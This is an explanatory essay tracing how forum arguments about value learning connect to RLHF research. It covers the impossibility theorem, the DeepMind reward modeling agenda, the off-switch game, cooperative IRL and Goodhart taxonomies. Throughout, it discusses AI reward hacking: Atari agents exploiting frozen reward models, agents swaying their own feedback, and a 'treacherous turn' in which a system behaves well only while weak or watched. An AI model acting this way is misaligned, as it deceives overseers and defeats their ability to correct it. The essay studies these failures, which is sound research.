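The reference list contains no forum posts, not even Armstrong's own, though it includes a 2011 conference paper by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong. The only link to the forum is in a footnote to the poker example and leads to a longer discussion of Alice. A later author who credits only the paper therefore *carries* the argument, in the sense defined earlier, and may not know that a post came first.

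Yudkowsky, Shah, Christiano and Leike did know about the result, since Armstrong and Mindermann thank them in the acknowledgments. Christiano and Leike are the first two names on the 2017 preferences paper.

### The assumption inside RLHF

The theorem applies to RLHF as well as IRL without modification, because a labeler's choice is also behavior. In summarization, each situation is a pair of summaries on a screen, and the action is a click on one of them. The labeler's policy specifies a choice for every possible pair. Unlimited comparisons would reveal the whole policy but nothing more.

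RLHF does add one restriction, since the reward model must give each summary a single score. If a labeler chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, no scores can make the labeler perfectly rational. No scores can make the labeler perfectly anti-rational either, because reversing their signs would then make the labeler perfectly rational. The restriction can therefore rule out both explanations together but not just one, and it never rules out a labeler with no preferences.

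The 2017 choice formula does make a choice between them. One can see how by adding a number β, often called the rationality coefficient:

P(B preferred) = exp(βR_B) / (exp(βR_A) + exp(βR_B))

A labeler with a large positive β nearly always picks the better summary, one with a β of zero picks at random, and one with a negative β tends to pick the worse summary. If labelers choose B 70% of the time, the data determine only the product β × (R_B − R_A), which is about 0.85. B's reward is then higher than A's by 0.85 if β = 1, higher by about 0.42 if β = 2, and lower by 0.85 if β = −1. The 2017 formula has no β, which amounts to setting it to 1. The size of β mostly affects the scale of the reward model's scores, but its sign determines which summary the AI learns to write.

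Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of assumption normative. It distinguishes between planner-reward pairs that produce the same behavior, so no observation of the person can support it. RLHF assumes that labelers tend to choose what is better by their own standards. Given that assumption and the exact formula, enough comparisons determine every score, up to a constant added to all of them that does not affect which summary is best. This makes an otherwise impossible problem solvable, but the scores can be wrong when the assumption fails, as it does for a labeler who wants accuracy but rewards length.

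Earlier work on biased choices had succeeded in the same way. Evans and coauthors inferred simulated people's tastes in restaurants while allowing for temptation and for ignorance about which places were open. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that this worked because the method considered only six kinds of planner, none of them anti-rational. They add that this is not a criticism, since nobody can infer preferences from behavior without assumptions. RLHF also relies on such an assumption, because it considers only one kind of planner.

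Armstrong and Mindermann also wanted something richer than a rule for choices. Their example is a spelling bee contestant who gets a letter wrong, curses, blushes and stares at the floor. The theorem implies that none of this reveals what the contestant wanted. People watching take the embarrassment as evidence of a mistake, and an AI could adopt the same rule, though it would need to be careful, because an AI that simply minimized signs of shame might find bad ways to do so. They hoped that a small number of such rules would be enough, since people largely agree about which behavior is irrational.

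Readers of the 2018 repost disputed how hard this would be. One argued that if a person picks up a kitchen knife and makes a sandwich when self-injury was equally possible, that alone is reason enough to discard reward functions that favor self-injury. The reader added that many other natural assumptions are available, so the theorem is not a strong argument against IRL. Armstrong agreed that any particular bad reward function is easy to reject, but replied that so many would remain that adding examples until only the right one was left would amount to writing that reward function by hand. Armstrong also denied wanting to abandon IRL and said the current aim was to get around the theorem.

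The reader had the better argument about RLHF as researchers practiced it in those years, because a single plausible assumption was enough to train useful systems. Armstrong's reply applies to ambitious value learning, where a reward function that is right about sandwiches but wrong about something rarer could do great harm.

### Learning the biases from data

If the problem can't be solved without an assumption about people's biases, and a wrong assumption leads to wrong conclusions, an obvious compromise is to learn the biases from data along with people's goals. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tested this with simulated people. Each moved around a 14-by-14 grid, in which seven squares carried a reward or a penalty, and sometimes slipped sideways. Some planned optimally. Others were shortsighted, overconfident or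 underconfident, or discounted the future too steeply. Among the steep discounters, the naive ones stopped at a small reward on the way to a large one, and the sophisticated ones took a longer, riskier route to avoid the temptation. Each type also had a version that made random errors.

A neural network served as the planner, predicting what the person would do from a map and a set of rewards. The researchers assumed that a person plans in the same way on every grid, but this wasn't enough, because a person who maximizes a reward still behaves the same as one who minimizes its opposite. They tried two ways of supplying the missing information, both of which depend on normative assumptions. In one, they revealed the true rewards on 7,000 grids, so that the network could learn how the person planned before inferring the rewards on 1,000 others. In the other, they revealed no rewards but first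 trained the network to imitate optimal planners, then let it adjust to the person's behavior while it inferred the rewards.

Shah and colleagues scored each method by giving its inferred rewards to a perfect planner and measuring what share of the maximum true reward the planner earned.

| Method | Average share of maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Assume the person is optimal | 67.0% |
| Assume better actions are more likely | 79.7% |
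| Learn the biases, with some rewards known | 89.5% |
| Learn the biases, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% |
| Learn the biases with neither kind of help | 2.6% |

The last row illustrates the theorem, and the paper's appendix contains a clearer example. On grids with rearranged walls, the network that had received no help predicted 72.4% of an optimal person's moves, while the network that started from an optimal planner predicted 63.6%. Yet the rewards inferred by the first network earned only 2.6% of the maximum in this case, and those inferred by the second earned 88.5%, so a researcher who chose between them by predictive accuracy would have picked the network that inferred much worse rewards.

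Learning the biases also introduced error, because it relied on neural networks, which plan only approximately. With an optimal person, the two assisted methods earned 86.9% and 88.5%, while an exact planner earned 98.1%. The exact planner made no allowance for biases, yet it earned between 96% and 99% with four of the five biased types. With an unbiased person who made random errors, it earned less than 9%. Systematic bias did little harm here because the person usually still reached the best square, which was most of what the AI needed to know. A task whose best outcome is less obvious would be a harder test. Shah and colleagues concluded that designers would need to combine flexible learning with what they already know about human biases.

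The project started from the idea that a superintelligent system would maximize some utility function, so researchers had to find the right one. By the end of 2020 Shah no longer accepted that premise, and in the AXRP interview was "not at all convinced" that the paper would matter for aligning very advanced AI. Shah also mostly accepted the defense that a model of human choice may not need much more than the simple formula, which gives every action some chance and makes better actions more likely. Shah was one of the people best placed to press the forum argument against RLHF, but had come to see this standard assumption as fairly reasonable, while still expecting it to lead to wrong conclusions about systematic mistakes.

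### Who cited the theorem

Shah and colleagues credit the finding that biases can't be learned without assumptions to Christiano's 2015 essay as well as to Armstrong and Mindermann. They also cite Steinhardt's post on misspecified models and the one Steinhardt wrote with Evans, giving blog addresses for all three texts. The paper appeared at ICML, a leading peer-reviewed machine learning conference, so conference standards didn't rule out citing forum texts. Shah also wrote a summary of the paper for the Alignment Forum, which CHAI announced in *Rohin Publishes "Learning Biases and Rewards Simultaneously"* (2019).

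DeepMind's *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* also cites the theorem, but only against IRL. Leike and colleagues list IRL among the alternatives to their own approach and give its reliance on behavior as a shortcoming. They write that some assumptions about human rationality can be relaxed, but that the problem is impossible to solve in full generality, a result they credit to Armstrong and Mindermann. Yet the same passage describes IRL as a form of reward modeling in which the feedback is behavior. Elsewhere they write that with unlimited data from the right distribution and a large enough model, "we can learn the correct reward function". The theorem shows that this is true only if one assumes a correct rule for interpreting the feedback.

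They come close to the same difficulty when they ask how an algorithm could learn to interpret feedback without already knowing how to interpret some of it. They propose starting with well-established kinds of feedback, such as preference labels, and building from there. This is in effect a normative assumption, though they don't connect it with the theorem.

They must have known of such results. Leike appears in the theorem paper's acknowledgments, and Tom Everitt and Shane Legg, who also cowrote the agenda, had coauthored a 2017 paper with a similar theorem about corrupted rewards. A better explanation is that they considered deliberate feedback easier to interpret than ordinary conduct. They observe that asking for coffee every morning at eight is much easier than making it at eight for several days so that a machine can learn from watching. A labeler, unlike a chess player who loses a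 queen, is trying to inform the system, so the assumption that choices reflect preferences is more plausible for the labeler, even if no number of comparisons can prove it.

The main language model papers kept this assumption. OpenAI's 2020 summarization paper and 2022 InstructGPT paper both fit reward models with the 2017 formula, without the 10% allowance for random answers. Both teams also checked how well labelers agreed with the researchers. These checks treat the researchers' judgment, which comes from outside the comparisons, as a guide to what counts as a good answer. Citing the theorem would not have changed either experiment.

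Researchers who study reward inference continued to work on the rule. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level*, a 2022 paper on the coefficient β, reports that overestimating people's rationality can badly damage what a system learns. Fitting β to real data for each type of feedback helped, even when people had systematic biases. The theorem implies that this fitting requires some independent knowledge of what people wanted, such as a task with a known goal.

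In the 2026 work on labeler bias, the need for a normative assumption is more prominent than the theorem. Shapira and colleagues can call agreement with a mistaken user a bias only because they count correcting the user as better, and that judgment isn't in the comparisons. Ghafouri and colleagues come closest to the theorem's conclusion when they object to richer models of noise.

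## DeepMind's 2018 reward modeling agenda

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, a long research plan by Leike and five coauthors, mentions the impossibility theorem in one clause. They reported no new experiments. They asked whether a reward model fitted to one user's feedback could eventually guide agents that outperform people at a wide range of tasks, and what might go wrong on the way. They warned readers not to treat the plan as a recipe for aligned agents. The paper came out between the first and second chapters of Shah's series and covers several of the same subjects, so the comparison with the forum is unusually direct.

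### Two assumptions and five challenges

Leike and colleagues wanted agents that behave according to their users' intentions, and their plan relied on two assumptions. The first was that "we can learn user intentions to a sufficiently high accuracy". They argued that most people can learn what others intend, and that machine learning models had already learned other fuzzy concepts, such as the visual difference between cats and dogs, when given enough labeled examples.

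Assumption 2 is that for many tasks people can evaluate an outcome more easily than produce the right behavior. If so, users can train agents to do things the users can't do themselves. Leike and colleagues compared this to finding a round trip that visits every point in a network exactly once, which can take exponentially long with known methods, although checking a proposed trip is quick. They conceded that the assumption fails for some tasks, such as yes-or-no questions, but argued that it holds again once the user also asks for an explanation. The comparison is a little generous, because a person judging a business plan can be fooled in a way that a check on a round trip can't.

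They then listed five challenges:

- Amount of feedback: users can label only so much, so the reward model has to generalize well from what they provide. As an example of the scale, the authors estimated that annotating every film over 40 minutes long in the Internet Movie Database would cost about $50 million.
- Feedback distribution: the reward model must also be right about situations the agent has never visited, where machine learning is least reliable.
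- Reward hacking: the agent may exploit errors in the reward model, or interfere with the feedback or the code that computes the reward. Leike and colleagues called the first of these possibly the method's greatest weakness.
- Unacceptable outcomes: some mistakes are too costly to make even once during training. There are emails that a personal assistant should never write.
- Reward-result gap: an agent with the correct reward function may still learn the wrong behavior, for instance because it explored too little.

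The five challenges don't include users who understand an outcome but consistently misjudge whether it is good, as in Christiano's and Steinhardt's essays. Leike and colleagues did observe that people are poor at giving numerical rewards, and that some outcomes are too complex for an unaided person to judge. For the second problem, they proposed that already trained agents help the user evaluate outcomes.

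### A different target from ambitious value learning

Eight days before the paper came out, Shah summed up the forum's case in *Future directions for ambitious value learning*. He wrote that a system can't do better than people without assumptions about which of their actions are mistakes. Merely matching people wouldn't be enough, because economic incentives would probably lead developers to use unsafe methods that exceed human performance. Leike and colleagues had a similar concern about incentives, and wanted aligned agents to cost no more and perform no worse than other agents so that nobody would have a reason to build unaligned ones.

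The example of cats and dogs doesn't answer this case. A network that reproduces people's labels for photographs of cats has learned what its designers wanted, because those labels are nearly always right. But people are often wrong about how a company should be run, and a network can reproduce their errors just as faithfully. Assumption 1 is about learning intentions accurately, and predicting labels accurately doesn't guarantee that when the labels are often wrong.

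But Leike and colleagues mostly wanted a "minimal viable product" and good enough accuracy. They wrote that users would communicate their intentions for the task at hand, without the agent having to learn all their preferences. This is close to what Christiano called narrow value learning. The paper relies on the distinction between learning a user's intentions for a task and learning all their preferences, but doesn't credit Christiano's 2015 essay or anyone else for it, so the distinction is unsourced in the terms introduced earlier.

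This defense is weaker for the tasks the agenda was meant to cover. The agenda's introduction names "running a business" as a complex task that machine learning should help with, and the goal was to find methods that would extend to superhuman performance in many general domains. Running a company was one of Christiano's examples of a task where a simple error model probably fails.

Assumption 2 is a stronger reply to the forum's arguments. Shah's argument was about systems that learn from what people do. If users only judge outcomes, their mistakes in acting matter much less, since a chess novice who keeps losing queens can still tell who won. Their mistakes in judging still matter, as they did in 2017 when evaluators rewarded a robot hand that only seemed to grasp an object. The plan therefore reduces the problem raised on the forum, by an amount that depends on the task.

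Leike and colleagues also set aside what they called the "preference payload", which covers whose preferences an agent should follow, how to weigh different users against each other, and when the agent should disobey. They described these questions as obviously important and cited academic work on social choice. They wrote that their own approach would suit any ethical view as long as users supplied enough feedback. Setting these questions aside is reasonable for one agent with one user, but it is harder with many labelers, because a single reward model fitted to all their comparisons already combines their preferences in some way.

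### A reward function for any behavior

Part of the plan's appeal was that one correct reward function would deal with a whole class of safety problems at once, including agents that resist being switched off and agents that cause needless side effects. To show that this was possible in principle, Leike and colleagues gave what they called a simple existence proof. Let H be the set of all histories, or courses of events, in which the agent behaves as it should. Every few steps, the agent receives

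reward = 1 if the history so far is in H, and 0 otherwise.

For an email assistant, H might contain every history in which the assistant sends only messages the user would approve of and lets the user turn it off. The assistant gets the most reward by staying in H, so a perfect reward maximizer would stay there.

In December 2018 Shah used nearly the same construction on the forum for the opposite purpose. Some forum writers had reasoned that a superintelligent AI would remove any inconsistency from its choices, that a consistent chooser acts as if it maximized a utility function, and that such a maximizer is dangerous if the function is even slightly wrong. Shah replied that one can write down a utility function for any system at all:

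U(history, action) = 1 if the system would take that action after that history, and 0 otherwise.

Whatever a system does, it maximizes some utility function, so saying that an AI maximizes one doesn't imply that it has goals, let alone dangerous ones. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, a 2021 AI Impacts reply to Shah, gives the example of a creature that just twitches around.

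In this case, Shah's forum post borrowed from the DeepMind paper. Shah noted that the construction was not new and cited the page where it appears. One of the paper's authors largely agreed in a comment under the post but added a technical correction. Suppose a system would take three more actions and then stop, earning 3 points under Shah's function. If it departed from its usual behavior at the third step, it would miss that point but might then run for ten more steps and finish with 12. The function would then favor a different system from the one it describes. To prevent this, a system must earn nothing after its first departure, which would leave it with 2 points in this example. Shah replied that the post was written on the assumption that the system never stops, in which case either version works.

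The two texts don't contradict each other. The existence proof rebuts the claim that no reward function could express something like "let yourself be switched off". It offers no other reassurance, because the same construction yields a reward function for an assistant that deletes its user's inbox. It also requires a complete list of good histories, and anyone who had that list would already have solved the problem. Leike and colleagues recognized these limits and went on to ask whether a network could represent such a function, learn it from a reasonable amount of data, and apply it correctly to new situations.

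Shah's argument also gives little reason to think that RLHF avoids producing systems that pursue goals. Shah expected that a system maximizing an explicitly represented utility function would usually pursue goals, since such a function has to be fairly simple. RLHF comes close to this case because training optimizes the policy against an explicit reward, although the trained policy need not use that reward. The DeepMind author who commented argued that a policy with no pattern would need a lookup table larger than the physical universe, so any AI that people can build will have more structure than Shah's function requires.

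AI Impacts argued that AI systems still face pressure to become consistent, since a system that has any preferences satisfies them less well when its choices conflict. Yudkowsky objected that reinforcement learning would eliminate systems that run in circles. Both replies add facts about how AI systems arise or change, which Shah had said the conclusion needs. Shah later came to think goal-directed systems were more likely because he found it more plausible that deep reinforcement learning could produce very advanced AI.

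### Uncertainty about the reward

An agent that isn't sure what people want has a reason to let them correct it. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues at Berkeley worked this out in *The Off-Switch Game*, which Hadfield-Menell discussed on the AXRP podcast in 2021. In the game, a robot can take an action, switch itself off, or leave the decision to a person, who either allows the action or switches the robot off. Suppose the robot thinks the action has a 70% chance of being worth 10 to the person and a 30% chance of being worth −20.

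| What happens | Expected value |
|---|---|
| The robot acts without asking | 7 − 6 = 1 |
| The robot switches itself off | 0 |
| The person decides and is always right | 7 |
| The person decides and errs at random 20% of the time | 0.8 × 7 − 0.2 × 6 = 4.4 |
| The person decides but allows every harmful action because it looks good | 7 − 6 = 1 |

The robot gains a lot by asking, even if the person is careless. But if the person's mistakes are systematic, as in the last row, it gains nothing by asking, so a robot that is uncertain about the reward still needs a good model of the person's errors.

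The robot also loses its incentive to ask if it settles on a single best guess. The most likely value here is 10, and a robot that treats this as certain can only lose time by asking. Arbital describes the same flaw in a simple use of IRL, where a system finds the reward function that best explains the user's behavior and then maximizes it. Such a system can behave badly when it has to learn and act at the same time. Russell later made uncertainty about human preferences a central principle of his book *Human Compatible* (2019), which Shah summarized for the EA Forum.

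Leike and colleagues considered uncertainty estimates a useful feature of a reward model. The estimates could help identify which situations most needed feedback, and the agent could defer to a person or act cautiously when uncertainty was high. They listed these estimates as a remedy for too little feedback, unfamiliar situations and the reward-result gap, but not for reward hacking or unacceptable outcomes. They also doubted that deep learning could yet estimate uncertainty well enough to make agents reliable in unfamiliar situations.

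Later RLHF papers did not build an agent that is uncertain about its reward. Even in 2017, when Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models, the disagreements among them only determined which clips labelers saw, and the policy received an average. In the language model papers from OpenAI and Anthropic, the policy receives one score for each answer, minus a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The penalty encourages caution, but it does not depend on how reliable the reward model is on the subject. A chatbot trained this way may still ask its user a clarifying question, but it does so because labelers preferred such responses, not because it has calculated that the user's answer would be worth having.

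Leike and colleagues recommended updating the reward model throughout training, so that users could correct exploits as the agent found them. Two of them, Leike and Legg, later worked with Armstrong on *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020), which shows how learning a reward while acting can go wrong. If the agent's reward depends on feedback it has yet to receive, the agent can increase its reward by influencing that feedback. For instance, an assistant that can choose which of two managers to consult might pick the one more likely to set an easy goal.

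### Objections to cooperative IRL

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had earlier proposed a framework in which asking, teaching and helping all follow from a single objective. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a person and a robot play a game that they start with the same prior probabilities over possible reward functions. The person then learns the true reward function, and both act to maximize it. Such games are also called assistance games.

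The paper's example shows why the person should sometimes choose an action that teaches the robot over the one with the highest immediate value. The person can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 52 cents to the person and a staple 48. Someone working alone would make two paperclips, worth $1.04. A robot that saw this and knew only that the two values add up to a dollar would infer that the person prefers paperclips, but not by how much. It would make 90 paperclips, for a total of $47.84. If the person gives up four cents by making one of each, the robot can infer that the two are worth about the same and make 50 of each, for a total of $51. A robot using ordinary IRL would misread that choice, because the method assumes that people do what is best for them.

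Leike and colleagues described cooperative IRL as a formal model of reward modeling and credited it with showing the importance of efficient communication between user and agent. They objected to it as a practical approach for two reasons. First, its results depend on the prior, so designers must specify probabilities over reward functions instead of a reward function. Second, nobody can compute and carry out the optimal solution, because designers can't dictate how users behave. In an ideal solution, the user might simply transmit the reward function in code, but people can't observe their own reward functions, and a user who could transmit one could give it to an ordinary reinforcement learning agent.

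The first objection applies to reward modeling too. When feedback is limited, a neural network's design influences which reward functions it will learn, so the design acts as a prior that nobody chose deliberately. Leike and colleagues came close to saying this in their section on inductive bias, where they warned that common networks could assign rewards approaching plus or minus infinity to extreme inputs.

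Researchers on assistance games had partly answered the second objection before Leike and colleagues raised it. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (June 2018) cut the computation by an exponential factor and dropped the requirement that the person act optimally. The robot can instead use any model of how people's actions depend on their reward. But that model is an error model, so designers who stop assuming that people act optimally have to supply the component that Christiano had called the main affair.

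In another reply, *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*, Shah and others described what reward modeling misses by separating learning what to do from doing it. A system that combines the two can plan around answers it doesn't have yet, for instance by making the dough for a pie while it waits to hear which filling someone wants. The paper's demonstrations were small, and work on assistance games stayed small in scale for years while RLHF spread to commercial chatbots. More recently, AssistanceZero, which Shallow Review lists under *Assistance games, assistive agents*, applied the idea to building in the video game Minecraft, where the assistant has to work out which of an enormous number of structures a person has in mind.

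### Informal sources in the reference list

Leike and colleagues had no rule against informal sources. For the possibility that an agent might tamper with its own score, they cited a page on a gaming website about running arbitrary code inside *Super Mario World*. Their forum texts and reports from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky cofounded, served these purposes:

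- Scott Garrabrant's LessWrong post "Sources of intuitions and data on AGI" (2018) supports a remark that theoretical work on agents was, for now, more an aid to intuition than a source of direct solutions.
- Arbital's page "Optimization daemons" (2016) supports the worry that an agent might create other agents with different goals.
- Christiano's blog essay "Directions and desiderata for AI alignment" (2017) is one of the works credited in the opening list of predecessors.
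- "Embedded agency" (2018), by Abram Demski and Garrabrant of MIRI, supports the point that an agent is part of its environment and may have no clean boundary with it.
- Nate Soares's MIRI report "The value learning problem" (2015) appears only in the opening list, despite its title.
- Two MIRI research agendas receive some discussion near the end. Leike and colleagues found overlap with their own problems in one and described the other as having "a very different flavor".

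The paper cites none of the eighteen posts on LessWrong's contents page for the value learning series. Timing explains the absence of Shah's own posts, the earliest of which were a few weeks old at most, but not that of the five reposts, which had been public for between one and three years. The paper's authors were in touch with the people who wrote the reposts, since they thanked both Christiano and Evans for detailed feedback.

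Academic substitutes explain more of the missing forum citations. Leike and colleagues cited the theorem paper for Armstrong's argument, and Evans's academic work on biased choices instead of the post he wrote with Steinhardt. They used forum texts and MIRI reports mostly to survey the field and describe research they weren't pursuing. When a forum argument was relevant to their own method, they cited a conference paper or, in the case of narrow value learning, nothing.

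### Replies on the forum

The day after the paper's release, Vika (2018) announced it on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum in *New safety research agenda*. Shah highlighted it in the *Alignment Newsletter*. Wei Dai, a frequent writer on the forum, asked in the comments on the announcement whether the plan was part of Christiano's, since Christiano had already written a post about applying reward modeling recursively. Dai later wondered whether the DeepMind authors had read that post.

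Leike wasn't sure how the two plans were related. The DeepMind group had understood Christiano's idea of amplification as something quite different when they developed their own. Christiano replied that recursive reward modeling fit the amplification framework, but that as far as Christiano knew, DeepMind had arrived at it mostly independently. Christiano thought training methods would probably take this form "even if people never read anything I write", and regretted that naming such a broad framework might have made it harder for others to get credit for ideas that fit it. The exchange is direct evidence that researchers who consulted Christiano and cited Christiano's papers could still reach a similar idea on their own.

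Dai's other question was closer to value learning. People's judgment is reliable only in a limited range of circumstances, and a very capable AI might quickly change a user's world until it lay far outside that range. Dai asked why the paper's section on reward hacking didn't mention this. Leike called it "an obviously important problem" but said it was outside the paper's scope, which was to align one agent with one user. Dai objected that the problem arises even with one user, giving the example of a user whose values give sensible answers in familiar situations and random ones elsewhere. If an agent steered the world into unfamiliar situations and maximized the random answers there, many people would refuse to call it aligned. Dai thought it would be fair to start by assuming that users are safe, as long as researchers stated the assumption and didn't make alignment look easier than it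 is.

No one in the thread mentioned the value learning series, although its first chapter had just ended on the same site. The series had also set aside Dai's problem. In a comment on its first post, *What is ambitious value learning?*, Dai had pointed out that people in unfamiliar circumstances may end up with different values and asked whether later posts would address this. Shah replied that there were no plans to do so.

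## Over-optimized reward models, 2018 to 2022

Forum writers had a general argument for expecting the reward hacking that worried Leike and colleagues. RLHF researchers soon encountered reward hacking in their own experiments, and they studied this argument more closely than any other compared here.

### Why a proxy fails under pressure

Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, an undated page named after a term Yudkowsky coined, gives the strong form of the argument by combining two older ideas. The first is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. For instance, IBM once paid programmers by the line of code, which rewarded long programs over good ones.

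The other idea, the optimizer's curse, concerns choices among uncertain estimates. Suppose an agent has ten possible actions. Five are worth $10 each, and the agent's estimates of their value have a standard deviation of $2. The other five are worth −$20 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $100. None of the estimates is biased, yet the agent will choose one of the bad actions about nine times in ten, because at least one of their five estimates usually comes out very high.

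Yudkowsky applied this to value learning. Let V be what people value and U the utility function an AI has learned as a stand-in. An AI that searches for the highest U will tend to find cases where U overstates V, even if the AI isn't hostile and U is right on average. Yudkowsky expected the problem to get worse as AI became more powerful, because a wider search finds smaller flaws.

On this view, making the AI uncertain about values only postpones the problem. Suppose its designers define human values by reference to human brains. While the AI knows little about brains, it listens when people object. Later it scans a brain, concludes that heroin best satisfies the definition, and no longer treats shouts of "stop" as evidence.

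Arbital concedes that nobody had yet worked out convincingly when the curse applies. Garrabrant had pointed out that it does little harm when U and V are positively correlated and follow a normal distribution. The option with the highest U is then still the best choice, and its V will probably be high, though not as high as its U suggests. An engineer can't tell from the argument alone whether a particular reward model is closer to this case or to the dangerous one.

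### From a LessWrong post to a paper

Garrabrant tried to separate the mechanisms at work. *The Three Levels of Goodhart's Curse*, a draft from 2017, had three of them, and a LessWrong post dated 30 December 2017 replaced it with four. Here they are for a reward model that scores written answers:

| Goodhart effect | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The score is quality plus noise, so choosing high scores also selects for noise. | The highest-scoring of a hundred answers is good, but not as good as its score. |
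| Extremal | The score tracks quality in familiar cases but not in extreme ones. | Longer answers are better up to a point, but the model keeps rewarding length beyond it. |
| Causal | Score and quality have a common cause, so raising one needn't raise the other. | Informative answers tend to be long, but padding adds no information. |
| Adversarial | Another agent arranges for high scores to serve its own goal. | A system with other aims behaves well only while people are testing it. |

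In the draft's example of the extremal effect, U can be any whole number from 0 to 1,000, and V equals U except when U is 1,000, where V is 0. The two are almost perfectly correlated, but choosing the highest U gives the lowest possible V. Garrabrant's example of the adversarial effect was the "treacherous turn", in which an AI does what people want while it is too weak to take over, then pursues its own goal once it is strong enough.

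Manheim and Garrabrant turned the post into an academic preprint, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018). Garrabrant explained in MIRI's *New paper* (2018) that David Manheim had helped write up the taxonomy. The preprint cites the post as its starting point and another LessWrong post, from 2014, for an earlier name for the regressional effect.

Manheim and Garrabrant added subtypes, such as dividing extremal effects into cases where a model is too simple to hold outside the range it was built on and cases where the world works differently outside that range. Their adversarial effects include incentives that backfire, as in the story of British officials in India who paid for dead cobras and led people to breed cobras. Most of their examples concern a "regulator" who relies on a metric, such as a teacher using test scores. They still called these effects fundamental to AI alignment,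 but no longer mentioned the treacherous turn.

They also left out the remedies in Garrabrant's post. For extremal effects, the post recommended choosing an option with a high score, but not so high that it lies far from the situations in which the proxy was learned. RLHF researchers adopted nearly the same remedy a year and a half later and credited it to other machine learning work.

The preprint gave academics something to cite. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) used the preprint's four categories to discuss metrics in online businesses and other systems that mix people and algorithms.

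Machine learning had its own account of the basic problem 18 months before Garrabrant's post. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) lists Goodhart's law, which it credits to economics, among the causes of reward hacking. It explains that an objective may seem closely tied to the task until a system optimizes it strongly. It also warns that a learned reward function may have pathologically high values somewhere in its large space of inputs. John Schulman, a co-author, later helped measure the effect in language models.

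### A frozen reward model in Atari

In the same month as DeepMind's agenda, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, reported what happens when an agent optimizes a reward model without further feedback. They trained agents on nine Atari games without showing them the score. Each agent first imitated an expert player, then trained against a reward model fitted to up to 6,800 comparisons. In most runs, a program with access to the true score made the comparisons instead of a human.

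Normally the labeler keeps judging new clips, and the reward model changes along with the agent. Ibarz and colleagues froze finished reward models from successful runs and used them to train new agents from scratch. This didn't significantly improve the results in any game, although a finished reward model should have made learning easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents did much worse. Their predicted reward rose dramatically while their game score fell, because they had found behavior to which the reward model wrongly assigned high reward.

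Such behavior doesn't last when a labeler is still involved, because once an agent exploits a loophole often, clips of it reach the labeler, who marks them down. The researchers found persistent reward hacking only with frozen reward models, though they also saw temporary drops in ordinary training, especially when labels were noisy. They concluded that continuing feedback is effective against reward hacking in Atari games. This remedy requires a labeler who can recognize the exploit, which a program that knows the true score can always do.

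Human labelers were less reliable. Their habit of rewarding progress had helped in Enduro in 2017. This time they favored clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in particular directions, which created "reward pits" where agents repeated useless behavior. Human feedback gave clearly worse results than the program's feedback in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong, and better results only in Beamrider.

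Ibarz and colleagues present the over-optimization argument in this paper. They credit the idea of reward hacking to *Concrete Problems* and to Everitt's doctoral thesis, and they cite no forum text. Garrabrant's taxonomy was less than a year old at the time, and they didn't need it to describe what they saw.

### Labelers who rewarded copying

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) moved the method from games to language in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. They started from GPT-2, an OpenAI language model, and had labelers choose the best of four samples. About 5,000 of these judgments were enough to teach the model to continue a story in a cheerful or a vividly descriptive style. For summaries, they collected 60,000 judgments on each of two datasets, one of news articles and one of Reddit posts.

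The summarizers learned to copy whole sentences from the source, which they did 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. Labelers nevertheless preferred their output to summaries written by people, 96% of the time on Reddit and 84% on news. Labelers also preferred an even cruder method, copying the first three sentences, to the trained model by 55% to 45% on Reddit posts and 60% to 40% on news.

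Part of the explanation is that copying is an easy way to be accurate. Labelers had instructions to penalize inaccuracy, but none about copying. When the researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset, they judged 26 and 29 of the copying models' summaries accurate, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained to imitate human summaries. But accuracy doesn't explain why labelers preferred copied sentences to human-written summaries. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labelers looked for copying as a shortcut, since it's much quicker to check whether a sentence appears in an article than to judge whether a paraphrase is true.

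In the Atari experiments, the reward model had misjudged what the labeler wanted. In the summarization experiments, it predicted its labelers well enough, but the labelers were a poor proxy for the researchers. Given four summaries of a Reddit post, two researchers picked the same one about 61% of the time, while a researcher and a labeler agreed less than half the time. Chance agreement would be 25%. Having the same labelers evaluate the finished model could not reveal the problem, and the researchers called that kind of evaluation "perilous". The problem was a practical case of the systematic error that Christiano, who coauthored the paper, had written about earlier.

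The paper cites no source for the idea that a policy may exploit a learned reward, and its references include neither *Concrete Problems* nor any forum text. The closest reference is a summarization paper by Paulus and colleagues, who warned that optimizing ROUGE, an automatic measure of overlap with a human-written summary, can make summaries worse. Their warning is about a hand-designed formula rather than a reward learned from people.

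### The divergence penalty

Ziegler and colleagues did take a precaution against exploitation. They subtracted a penalty from the reward for moving away from the original language model:

reward = r(x, y) − λ log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) )

Here x is the text to summarize, y is a summary, and r is the reward model's score. The original model writes that summary with probability ρ(y|x), and the policy in training writes it with probability π(y|x). λ sets the size of the penalty for moving away from the original model. If the policy raises a summary's probability from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10, the logarithm of π/ρ is about 4.6. The penalty is then 0.46 at the λ of 0.1 that the researchers used for news, and 0.14 at the 0.03 they used for Reddit.

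The logarithm, averaged over everything the policy writes, is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the policy and the original model. It is measured in nats and is zero when the two models are identical. The researchers credited the penalty to work by Jaques and colleagues on music and dialogue. They wanted it to keep the output varied, to keep the policy where the reward model was still valid, and to keep stories coherent, since labelers judged only their style. When they tested a policy without the penalty, using an automatic measure of cheerfulness as the reward, it produced nonsense such as "easily easily easily".

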